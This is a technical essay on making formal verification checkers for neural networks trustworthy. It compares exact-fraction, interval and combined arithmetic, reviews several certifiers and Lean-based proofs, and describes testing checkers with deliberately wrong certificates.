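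Once the certifier has confirmed that every entry of P is finite, each round follows Tobler and colleagues' truncated procedure with two changes. The certifier uses exact rational arithmetic to divide P by c, an upper bound on its Frobenius norm. It then rounds the resulting entries to double precision, instead of truncating them to 16 decimal places, to get the next A. The recorded error also grows to δ = t₁ + ξ/c, where t₁ bounds the norm of the rounding error and ξ is the lemma's error bound.

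On the way back through the rounds, the certifier replaces a bound s with √(c·(s + δ)), rounded up. The result is never too low. If s is at least the norm of the next A, then c·(s + t₁) is at least the norm of P, and adding ξ gives at least the norm of AᵀA, which is the square of the norm of A. Murray proved the whole procedure correct in the proof assistant Rocq for every run in which the checks for finite values succeed. If one fails, the program certifies nothing.

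The bound on the Frobenius norm also starts from a floating-point sum, which is enlarged to cover its rounding error. For a 512 × 512 matrix, this sum has 262,144 terms, and writing (1 + 2^-53)^262,144 as an exact fraction would take about 14 million binary digits. Murray therefore uses the shorter expression nr/(1 − nr) here, with n = 262,144 and r = 2^-53.

### What the 19.5 seconds measure

Murray's program takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network. On the three image networks that both certifiers handle, the norms it computes differ from the exact program's by at most 3.5 × 10^-11 of their size in every layer, so the correction for rounding reduces accuracy very little.

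The speed is harder to interpret because the two measurements differ in much more than the arithmetic. Dividing 19 hours by 19.5 seconds gives about 3,500, but Tobler and colleagues ran compiled Dafny code on a 2021 laptop with an M1 Pro processor, while Murray ran Python with a fast library for fractions on an M4. Murray's program also did more work, because it bounds a second norm for each layer, the norm of the weights' absolute values.

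The largest confounder is matrix size. The CIFAR-10 network's first weight matrix, M, is 512 × 3,072. Tobler and colleagues compute MᵀM, which is 3,072 × 3,072, whereas Murray computes MMᵀ, which is only 512 × 512 and leads to the same norm. According to Murray, this change alone cuts the time for that layer from minutes to seconds.

Counting multiplications gives a rough estimate of how much the smaller product would have sped up the exact program. Over 12 rounds, the larger product needs about 3.2 × 10^11 multiplications and the smaller one 2.3 × 10^9, about 140 times fewer. If the exact program's running time is proportional to this count, the smaller product would have reduced it from 19 hours to roughly 10 minutes without any floating point. The change of arithmetic, the newer laptop and the different program would together account for the remaining speedup, a factor of about 30.

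Murray's timings for other networks also show where the remaining time goes. The table gives the number of entries in the smaller product, summed over the hidden layers. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and its network has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

| Network | Matrix entries | Seconds | Microseconds per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 131,072 | 5.5 | 42 |
| Fashion MNIST | 245,760 | 10.3 | 42 |
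| EMNIST, 62 classes | 425,984 | 18.4 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 425,984 | 19.5 | 46 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 2,097,152 | 90.8 | 43 |
| HIGGS | 4,195,088 | 192.4 | 46 |

The time per entry hardly varies. HIGGS takes 35 times as long as MNIST, but would take about 250 times as long if the floating-point matrix products dominated. So nearly all the time goes into handling each entry as a fraction. The program could probably avoid most of that work by rounding c up to a power of two. The proof works for any positive c, and dividing by a power of two is exact in floating point unless the result is extremely small.

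In this design, if the floating-point product P is too small by more than ξ, the computed norm can be too low, and the certifier can then accept inputs it should reject. The check for finite entries catches overflow but not a wrong finite value. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the matrix library computes ordinary dot products, in any order, in full double precision. Strassen's method, a faster way to multiply large matrices, computes different intermediate sums, so the lemma doesn't cover it.

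### Intervals first, fractions for undecided leaves

An interval checker usually needs only the upper end of its bound. If it also computes the lower end, it can distinguish a certificate that fails from one it cannot decide. For the small network with y = h1 − h2 and the slope a = 0.333, three-digit intervals place the certificate's bound on y between 0.331 and 0.337, and the exact bound is 0.334.

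| Property | Interval check | Exact check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y ≤ 0.34 | accepts | not needed |
| y ≤ 0.335 | undecided | accepts |
| y ≤ 0.333 | undecided | rejects |
| y ≤ 0.33 | rejects | not needed |

The checker falsely rejected y ≤ 0.335 when it used intervals alone. If it falls back on the exact check, it gives the same verdict as an exact checker on every property, provided that the interval check and the exact check both work correctly.

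The checking time depends on how often the fallback runs. Suppose an interval check takes a millisecond per leaf, an exact check takes a second, and the interval check can't decide one leaf in 10,000. Checking a certificate with a million leaves then takes 1,000 seconds of interval arithmetic and 100 seconds of exact arithmetic, or about 18 minutes. Checking every leaf exactly would take more than 11 days.

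In general, if a fraction f of the leaves is undecided and an exact check takes k times as long as an interval check, the average cost per leaf is 1 + f·k interval checks:

| Undecided leaves | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 11 | 81 |
| All | 101 | 1,001 | 8,001 |

The last column is probably pessimistic because it uses the largest ratio between the Imandra checker and Marabou's C++ checker, and that ratio reflects slow data structures as well as exact arithmetic.

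Nobody seems to have measured f for neural network certificates. In 2022, Marabou's checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, which cvc5 then solved again. That rate isn't a measurement of f, because a rejected leaf isn't the same as an undecided one. We can estimate f roughly by dividing the width of the interval by the range of the leaves' margins. If rounding makes the intervals 0.0004 wide and the margins are spread evenly over a range of 1, about one leaf in 2,500 is undecided. With k = 1,000, checking a leaf then takes on average 1.4 times as long as the floating-point check alone.

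The estimate fails when margins cluster around zero. If the certificate proves a property with no margin, such as y ≤ 1/3 with a = 1/3, the interval check is always inconclusive. Proof minimisation also pushes margins towards zero. An attacker could write a certificate in which every leaf needs an exact check, which would slow the checker but not cause a false acceptance. The checker can limit this delay by rejecting any certificate that exceeds a set number of exact checks.

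A wrong interval is more serious, because if a rounding fault makes the upper end too low, the checker accepts the leaf without running the exact check. When one leaf in 10,000 is undecided, nearly all acceptances depend on floating point alone, so the exact check reduces false rejections but gives almost no protection against false acceptances.

Rechecking a random sample of the accepted leaves exactly would give some protection. With k = 1,000, rechecking one leaf in 1,000 raises the average work per leaf from 1.1 to 2.1 interval checks. The checker should compare the exact bound with the interval, not just the two verdicts, because a wrong interval often leads to the right verdict. If a fault affects 1% of a million leaves, 1,000 random rechecks miss it about once in 23,000 runs. If it affects a single leaf, they miss it 99.9% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good test for systematic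 faults, but it can't replace a proof that the intervals are correct.

### Exact formulas evaluated in intervals

A checker can also use exact fractions first and interval arithmetic afterwards. Preciado (2026) does this for a problem in control theory in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*. A system is contracting if nearby trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. One way to prove this is to find a contraction metric, a matrix that defines distance at each state. The metric and the system's equations determine another matrix, C(x), and the proof requires that C(x) has no positive eigenvalue at any state x in a given box.

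A learning program proposes a metric, and the verifier tests it on a grid. Let h(x) be the largest eigenvalue of C(x), divided by a positive scale factor. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance and every state lies within τ of a grid point, then showing that h is at most −L·τ at every grid point proves that h is at most 0 at every state.

The verifier treats the metric's stored double-precision parameters as exact numbers. For polynomial metrics and systems, it computes the coefficients and derivatives of the entries of C(x) as exact fractions, then rounds them outward to double precision. It then uses interval arithmetic, rounding outward by moving each bound to the adjacent floating-point number instead of switching rounding modes. For functions such as the sine, it calls MPFR with directed rounding. For large batches, it interpolates between tabulated values and adds the largest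 possible interpolation error, which is w²/8 times the largest second derivative for cells of width w. For the sine, this is about 1.3 × 10^-7 with cells 0.001 wide.

In one polynomial example, the grid has 2,001 × 2,001 points, L is at most 19.71 and τ is about 0.001415, so h must be at most −0.02787 at every point. The verifier proved that h is at most about −0.0494, which leaves a margin of 0.0215. This is much larger than typical rounding errors in double precision.

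Building the formula exactly also avoids some of the extra width that repeated variables cause in interval arithmetic. In the small network with a = 0.333, exact algebra gives y ≤ 0.0005x + 0.3335. Rounding this outward to three digits and evaluating it at x = 1 gives y ≤ 0.335, whereas using interval arithmetic from the start gave y ≤ 0.337.

This order saves work when one exact formula is evaluated many times, here about four million. Relaxation certificates usually have different lines for each piece of the input region, so a checker would have to build a new formula for each piece. Preciado also tried a small neural network as the metric. The network has no polynomial coefficients, so the verifier propagates intervals through it instead.

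The guarantees depend on the stated assumptions that double-precision arithmetic follows the IEEE standard, with rounding to nearest and without flushing tiny numbers to zero, and that MPFR rounds in the specified direction. The published package includes tests of these assumptions. Overflow and invalid operations make the verification fail. The verifier also uses ordinary floating point to discard unpromising metrics early, but these results can never lead to an acceptance. The final comparison uses the intervals, so a wrong interval can lead to an unjustified acceptance, and the rounding must be trusted even though the coefficients are exact.

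### Two arithmetics to audit

Combining two arithmetics means an auditor has to read not only the code for fractions but also floating-point code that depends on the compiler and the processor, and a proof that connects the two. In Murray's certifier and in the interval checker with an exact fallback, a fault in either part can cause a false acceptance. The interval checker, for example, accepts a leaf if the intervals prove it or, failing that, if the fractions do. If the only reason for combining them is to save time, the auditor has to accept a larger trusted computing base in exchange.

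If a checker accepts a leaf only when both the interval check and the exact check accept it, a false acceptance requires both to be wrong about the same leaf. An auditor who trusts the exact check can therefore ignore the interval check. But the checker has to run the exact check on every leaf it accepts, which in a valid certificate is every leaf, so the intervals save time only on invalid certificates.

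Floating point can save time without being trusted if a number is harder to find than to check. Preciado's polynomial example also has a solution that needs no grid, a constant metric with 12 and 1 on the diagonal. For this metric, the matrix −C(x) has 14.4 and 1.2 on the diagonal and −2x₁ off the diagonal, where x₁ lies between −2 and 2. To prove the condition with a margin of 0.05, one subtracts 0.05 from both diagonal entries and checks that their product exceeds the square of the off-diagonal entry. At x₁ = ±2, the product is 14.35 × 1.15 = 16.5025 and the square is 16. Because the matrix entries depend linearly on x₁, checking these two endpoints covers the whole box. Preciado found the metric by hand, but the check would be just as valid if a faulty floating-point search had suggested it.

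The same idea could remove the floating-point product from the trusted part of Murray's certifier. To prove that the norm of a matrix M is at most s, it is enough to show that B = s²I − MMᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix. A floating-point program proposes s and a matrix R for which RᵀR is slightly less than B. The checker then computes E = B − RᵀR exactly and checks that each diagonal entry of E is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If so, E has no negative eigenvalue. RᵀR has none either, whatever numbers R contains, so their sum B has none.

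For the column (1.01, 0.333), the checker only has to confirm that 1.130989 is at most 1.0684². For CIFAR-10's first layer, the check takes about 4 × 10^8 multiplications of short integers, since MMᵀ is symmetric and the checker computes it only once. The exact certifier needs about 1.6 × 10^11 multiplications of longer numbers for that layer, even using the same symmetry. The speed of the new check would still need to be measured. The proposed s would have to exceed the true norm by perhaps one part in a billion to leave room for the rounding errors in R. The check needs neither the error lemma nor any square roots, and a wrong product could only cause a rejection.

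Exact integer programming already separates the two arithmetics in this way. Eifler and Gleixner's solver derives its cuts with directed rounding, because deriving them exactly would require factorising large matrices using fractions. The solver's answers are exact in theory, but Eifler and Gleixner point out that users may not fully trust such a complex program. The solver therefore writes a certificate in VIPR, a format that a checker can verify with simple branching logic and basic arithmetic. If the rounding code produces an invalid cut, the exact checker rejects the certificate. Eifler and colleagues relied on such a certificate for their proof about families of sets, so the proof doesn't depend on the solver being correct. They also used Coq to confirm that the certificate starts from the right integer program.

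Fast floating point saves less at a Farkas leaf, because the verifier has already found the multipliers, which is the hard part. The checker only has to multiply the constraints by them and add the results, but an exact checker must do this at every leaf. For a certificate with millions of leaves, the designer must either trust interval arithmetic or make the exact check fast, mainly by keeping its numbers short and skipping zeros.

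## Counting the code and hardware that must be trusted

A designer can compare exact fractions, intervals and a combination of the two by listing every part whose failure could cause a false acceptance. The line counts below come from existing programs, so they are rough sizes, not minimums for each design.

| Trusted part | Exact | Interval | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File reader | Parsers for network, property and certificate; decimals become fractions | The same parsers; decimals become enclosures | The same parsers, with either conversion |
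| Network semantics | A definition of each layer, plus an error term for a deployed network | The same | The same |
| Checking rules | 25 lines for the tree walk and bound updates in the Imandra checker, plus the tests they call | Similar rules, plus bounds on leftover coefficients | About 2,000 lines of Python for a whole certifier |
| Number library | Long integers: a few thousand lines for a small library, far more for a fast one | A few short functions, more for exponentials | Long integers and floating-point routines |
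| Compiler | Must translate integer code correctly | Must also preserve rounding | Must do both |
| Processor features | Integer instructions | Also floating point, rounding mode, no flushing | Also floating point |
| Prover kernel | Only if there is a proof | The same, plus 398 lines of floating-point definitions in Coq | The same as for its parts |

The 25 lines are two functions that Desmartin and colleagues print in full. One has 15 lines and walks the proof tree, and the other has 10 and updates the bounds at a split. They call other functions to test the leaves, so the complete checker is longer. The 2,000 lines are Murray's complete certifier for deployed networks. For comparison, neural network verifiers have more than 20,000 lines. Modern solvers for integer programs have several hundred thousand, according to *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy,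 2017).

The file reader deserves as much attention as the arithmetic. In the benchmark by George and colleagues, a Python script converts the network and property files to another format before Lean reads them. If the script swapped two weights, Lean would correctly check a certificate for the wrong network. An auditor can catch many such errors by comparing the outputs of the original and converted networks on the same inputs.

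### Exact arithmetic with a wrong rule

viprchk, the reference checker for VIPR certificates, shows how a program can calculate without error and still accept a false claim. Cheung and colleagues wrote it in C++ to confirm the statements in a certificate one by one. It uses GMP, a library for long integers and fractions, so none of its calculations round.

Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, constructed a wrong certificate that viprchk accepts. The problem is to maximise x1 + x2, where each variable is 0 or 1. The maximum is 2, but the certificate claims it is 1. It lists the solution (0, 1), which has the value 1, and derives x1 + x2 ≤ 1 from it. This is invalid because a solution with the value 1 shows only that the maximum is at least 1. The original specification doesn't state the general conditions for this rule, so an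 auditor comparing the code with it might not notice the missing test.

In another of their examples, the problem has no solution and the certificate lists none, yet viprchk prints that it successfully checked a solution for feasibility. A person or script that reads only this message could easily misinterpret the result.

viprchk also relies on the solver to tell it when it can free memory. Each derived statement comes with the position of the last statement that uses it, and viprchk deletes the statement after that point. A wrong position can make viprchk reject a correct derivation. This is only a false rejection, but it means that the verdict depends on information that viprchk hasn't checked.

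A checker should handle any file correctly, even though Wood and colleagues consider it unlikely that an established solver would produce such certificates.

Their own checker translates the whole certificate into a logical formula with no unknowns. They used Why3, a program verification tool, to prove that the formula is true exactly when the certificate is valid, and they evaluate the formula with the solver cvc5. The proof covers the mathematical definition of the translation but not the program that performs it, so an auditor still has to trust that program and cvc5. Because the formula has no unknowns, a much simpler tool could evaluate it.

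Their work also shows that adding conditions to the rules can make a checker reject certificates needlessly. When VIPR merges two branches of a search, it doesn't require each branch to have used the assumption that separates it from the other. If a branch didn't use its assumption, the merge is unnecessary but harmless. A stricter rule would have rejected a number of the certificates they tested.

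### The library that handles the fractions

Even if its rules are right, an exact checker depends on its number library. viprchk uses GMP directly, and Murray's Python program uses it through gmpy2. GMP includes assembly code for many processors and several multiplication methods, chosen by the length of the numbers. GMP is far larger than a typical checker, and few auditors will read it.

GMP has been heavily used for years, but it has had bugs. In one, CVE-2021-43618, a specially crafted file could make the function that reads integers in GMP's raw binary format write past the end of a memory buffer on 32-bit computers. A checker that used this function to read untrusted certificates would have been vulnerable. GMP's developers also warn that compilers often miscompile the library, and they tell users to run its test suite after building it. Exact arithmetic therefore depends on the compiler,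 though not on the rounding mode.

A checker may not need such a large library. With short dyadic slopes, the coefficients in the eight-layer example fit in six 64-bit words. Schoolbook multiplication of two such numbers takes 36 word multiplications, and the advanced methods save time only on much longer numbers. GMP comes with mini-gmp, a library that uses simple methods and consists of a few thousand lines of ordinary C.

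Even simple code can lose a carry. Adding 1 to a word of 64 ones gives 0 and a carry into the next word. A random word is all ones only once in 2^64 cases, so code that mishandles only this case works for nearly all inputs. The test numbers should therefore include long runs of ones and zeros. WhyMP, another long-integer library, relies on proof instead of tests. Its developers used Why3 to verify algorithms based on GMP's, then generated C code from them. The code generator and the C compiler remain in the trusted computing base.

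A checker can also test the library's results with a little independent code, as people used to check multiplication by casting out nines. For example, 1,234 and 5,678 leave remainders of 1 and 8 when divided by 9, so their product should leave 1 × 8 = 8. The correct product, 7,006,652, does. If a lost carry had changed the result to 7,005,652, the remainder would be 7.

For a certificate, the program would use a large prime such as 2^61 − 1 instead of 9. A check without division consists of additions and multiplications followed by a comparison. Once the inputs are integers, the program can repeat the entire sum for a leaf using remainders, which fit in one word, and compare only the final totals. This test always detects a carry lost in the last addition, because the lost carry changes the total by a power of two, which is never a multiple of an odd prime. The test would miss an error that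 is a multiple of the prime, and it doesn't cover the comparison that follows the arithmetic.

### Intervals without processor rounding

An interval checker that uses floating point needs no arbitrary-precision integers, and its arithmetic code can fit on a page. But the source code doesn't determine which way the program rounds, because compilers can ignore the rounding mode and libraries can change it. An auditor therefore has to examine a particular build on a particular processor, and a line count makes this design look easier to trust than it is.

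Integer arithmetic avoids this problem. In *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs*, Keller (2026) studies how small a convex shape can be if every curve of length 1 fits inside it. Part of the proof uses intervals whose endpoints are integer multiples of 2^-56. The program stores the integers and rounds outward.

For example, if the program used thousandths instead of multiples of 2^-56, it would calculate 0.333 × 1.5 by multiplying 333 by 1,500 to get 499,500 millionths. Dividing by 1,000 gives 499 with a remainder, so the lower end is 0.499 and the upper end is one step higher, 0.500. An auditor can see the direction of rounding in the source code, and the compiler has no rounding mode to ignore.

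In C, dividing −499,500 by 1,000 gives −499 because integer division rounds towards zero. The lower end of the interval should be −500, so the program has to subtract 1 from the result whenever dividing a negative number leaves a remainder.

A checker for neural networks could use the same representation. A step of 2^-56 is about 1.4 × 10^-17, which is small enough for most properties if the network's values are near 1. The smallest float32 weights are far below this step, so the checker would have to enclose them between 0 and 2^-56. Products need two or more machine words, so the arithmetic would be slower than the processor's floating point. But the checker would have the same compiler and processor requirements as an exact checker, and its numbers would stay short without a truncation proof.

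### What a proof assistant takes over

A proof assistant can be used to prove that whenever the checker accepts, the property holds. An auditor then reads the theorem and the definitions and axioms it depends on, instead of having to find every error in the checking code by reading it. The auditor must still trust the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks proofs. Attempting such a proof would have exposed viprchk's reversed inequality, because x1 + x2 ≤ 1 doesn't follow from the existence of a solution with the value 1.

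The theorem must be about the program that runs. In the Imandra checker, the theorem covers the function valid_proof, which walks the proof tree and checks that the table of equations has consistent dimensions. An auditor should confirm that the final program calls valid_proof and not just the tree walk.

Auditors also need to read the statement in the prover's own files. One lemma in the published paper by Desmartin and colleagues states that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every case. As printed, it puts an upper bound of 0 on the neuron's input in the branch where the neuron is on, which would exclude every positive input and make the lemma false. The code in the same paper correctly sets a lower bound of 0. The mistake seems to be a misprint, but an auditor who relied on the paper would check the wrong statement.

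Murray's certifier has a proof in Rocq, but the program is separate Python code that Rocq does not check. To test it, Murray confirmed that the part for real-valued networks exactly reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' verified program on three networks. He had no verified program to compare against for the part that handles the deployed network's rounding, so he audited that code by hand. Generating the program from the Rocq proof would close the gap between the proof and the code, but he leaves this to future work.

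Murray used generative AI to write both the Python program and the Rocq proof. This matters less for the proof, because Rocq checks every step and Murray reviewed the definitions, the axioms and the main theorems. Another auditor would still have to read all 2,000 lines of the Python program.

In TorchLean, George and colleagues' Lean framework, the strength of a check's guarantee depends on which kind of number the check uses. Lean's kernel has no definition of what the built-in floating-point operations compute.

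TorchLean's interval proofs use IEEE32Exec, a model of float32 arithmetic that defines every bit of the result, including for infinities and NaN. George and colleagues proved that its core operations round the exact result correctly as long as all values are finite. The proof doesn't establish that a given processor produces the same bits, but a checker that calculates with IEEE32Exec doesn't need the processor's floating point.

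The benchmark replay on the handwritten-digit network used built-in floating-point numbers, so its result depends on the conversion script, Lean's compiler and runtime system, and the processor's floating-point instructions. It also depends on the rounding errors being smaller than the margins, which nobody has proved. The paper labels these results "Lean-verified", so readers have to look up the number type to discover these dependencies.

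Speed was probably one reason for using the built-in numbers. With them, the slowest replay took 22.6 seconds for 30 properties. In another experiment, which refined a neural controller for a physical system, an ordinary PyTorch version took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean with IEEE32Exec took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The two programs differ in more than their number types, so this ratio overstates the slowdown from the arithmetic by an unknown amount.

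### Checking in the kernel or in compiled code

A checker that has been proved correct must still run on each certificate. Lean can turn a successful run into a theorem in two ways. The kernel can evaluate the checker by working through its definitions, or the native_decide tactic can compile the checker, run the machine code and record the answer as an axiom. Compiled code is normally much faster, but the theorem then depends on the compiler being correct.

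Keller used only the kernel, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) used compiled code for the largest certificate, which supports a bound on the running time of an algorithm that finds a spanning tree with as many leaves as possible.

| | Covering curves (Keller) | Spanning trees (Gaspers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed size | 32 MB in two certificates | 45 MB |
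| Amount to check | 538,827 leaves | About 3.7 million conditions |
| Arithmetic | Integer intervals for one certificate, fractions for the other | Fractions |
| Evaluation in Lean | Kernel | Compiled code, in 472 theorems |
| Trusted besides the kernel | Nothing in Lean | Lean's compiler |

Keller's final theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The build lists the theorem's axioms and fails if it finds any other axiom, including the one Lean uses to mark an unfinished proof. Verifying both certificates took 4 hours and 55 minutes on a computer with 64 logical processors.

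One of the two certificates resembles a tree of Farkas vectors with fractions as multipliers. The kernel took 59 minutes to check its 12,663 leaves, about 0.28 seconds per leaf. At that rate, the 1.46 million leaves in Isac and colleagues' collision avoidance tests would take nearly five days on the same computer. This estimate is rough because the leaves contain different calculations, but it suggests that kernel checking is practical for thousands of leaves and slow for millions.

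Gaspers proved the checking functions correct in Lean's kernel, then ran them as compiled code on 170 MB of generated data. An auditor therefore has to trust the compiler, but not the functions' logic. Two Python programs had already checked the same certificate in exact fractions, in about 46 and 16 minutes with four processes. The second was written from the mathematical definitions and reuses no code from the first. The AI model Claude wrote both programs and the Lean code, so they could still share a misunderstanding. The Lean proof limits this risk because it connects the checked conditions to the theorem.

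Lean also lets a programmer attach outside code to a function, as TorchLean does for calculations on graphics processors. The compiled program then runs the outside code, which the kernel never examines, so an auditor of a compiled check should search the source for such attachments.

Checking a proof with Lean's standard kernel still requires trusting a number library, because the kernel uses GMP for large natural numbers. Rechecking the proof with an independently written kernel that uses a different number library would guard against errors in the first kernel or in GMP.

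### Testing a checker with wrong certificates

To judge a checker, an auditor can start with the line that prints the acceptance message and work backwards to find which tests must succeed first and which number types they use. In TorchLean's replay, this would show that the tests use built-in floating-point numbers. If there is a proof, the auditor confirms that its theorem is about the function that runs, and lists its axioms. The auditor also records the library and compiler versions and the compiler options.

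The next step is to confirm that the checker rejects invalid certificates. Each should differ from a valid certificate in only one place, so that its rejection shows that a particular test works.

Suppose the property for the small network with y = h1 − h2 is y < −0.1, which is false because y is 0 at x = −1. When the first neuron is on, y is always −1, so that leaf has a valid Farkas vector. When the neuron is off, adding the four constraints gives 0 ≤ 0.1, which is not a contradiction. Someone forging a certificate could try the following changes.

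| Change to the certificate | Why a faulty checker accepts | Missing test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use −1 for all four multipliers | The sum becomes 0 ≤ −0.1 | No multiplier is negative |
| Write each −1 as 1/(−1) | The numerators are positive | Every denominator is positive |
| Omit the leaf for the off state | The remaining leaf is valid | Each split has two branches |
| Use the on state for both branches | Both leaves are valid | The branches cover both states |
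| Replace −y ≤ 0.1 with −y ≤ −0.1 | The sum becomes 0 ≤ −0.1 | Every constraint comes from the problem |

The property y < 0 is another test. It is also false at x = −1, but the sum for the off state is 0 ≤ 0. A checker that tests whether the right-hand side is at most 0, instead of below 0, would accept the property.

The auditor should also run the checker on a valid certificate paired with the wrong network. If the bias of the second neuron changes from 0.5 to −1, y reaches 0.5 at x = 1, so the old certificate for y < 0.1 must fail. The leaf for the off state remains valid because it doesn't use this bias. In the other leaf, the sum changes from 0 ≤ −1.1 to 0 ≤ 0.4, which is no longer a contradiction. A checker that still accepts is probably reading the network from the certificate instead of the original file.

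For a relaxation certificate, the auditor can lower one line until it falls slightly below the ReLU at an endpoint, or make one neuron's range slightly too narrow. An interval checker also needs rounding tests for each operation.

A rejection is informative only if the checker would have accepted the certificate without the error. Murray's certifier rejected all 868 false certificates he tested, but 598 of them came from networks with deliberately large biases, for which it accepts nothing at the standard distances. For another 30, it did not process the network because half precision was too coarse. A program that rejected everything would have passed the same test, so the rejections are more convincing alongside the certifier's high acceptance rates on most of the unaltered networks.

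In Gaspers's more specific test, the second Python program rejected each altered copy of the certificate at the expected condition. This rules out rejection for an unrelated reason, such as a formatting error, before the program reached that condition.

The auditor can then remove one test at a time from a copy of the checker and run the wrong certificates again. At least one of them should pass. If none does, either the collection lacks a suitable example or another part of the checker makes that test unnecessary. For a VIPR checker, the auditor can use Wood and colleagues' certificate with the reversed inequality. Wrong certificates can only reveal mistakes somebody thought to look for, so they can't replace a soundness proof, but they test the program that runs, including its file reader and compiler.
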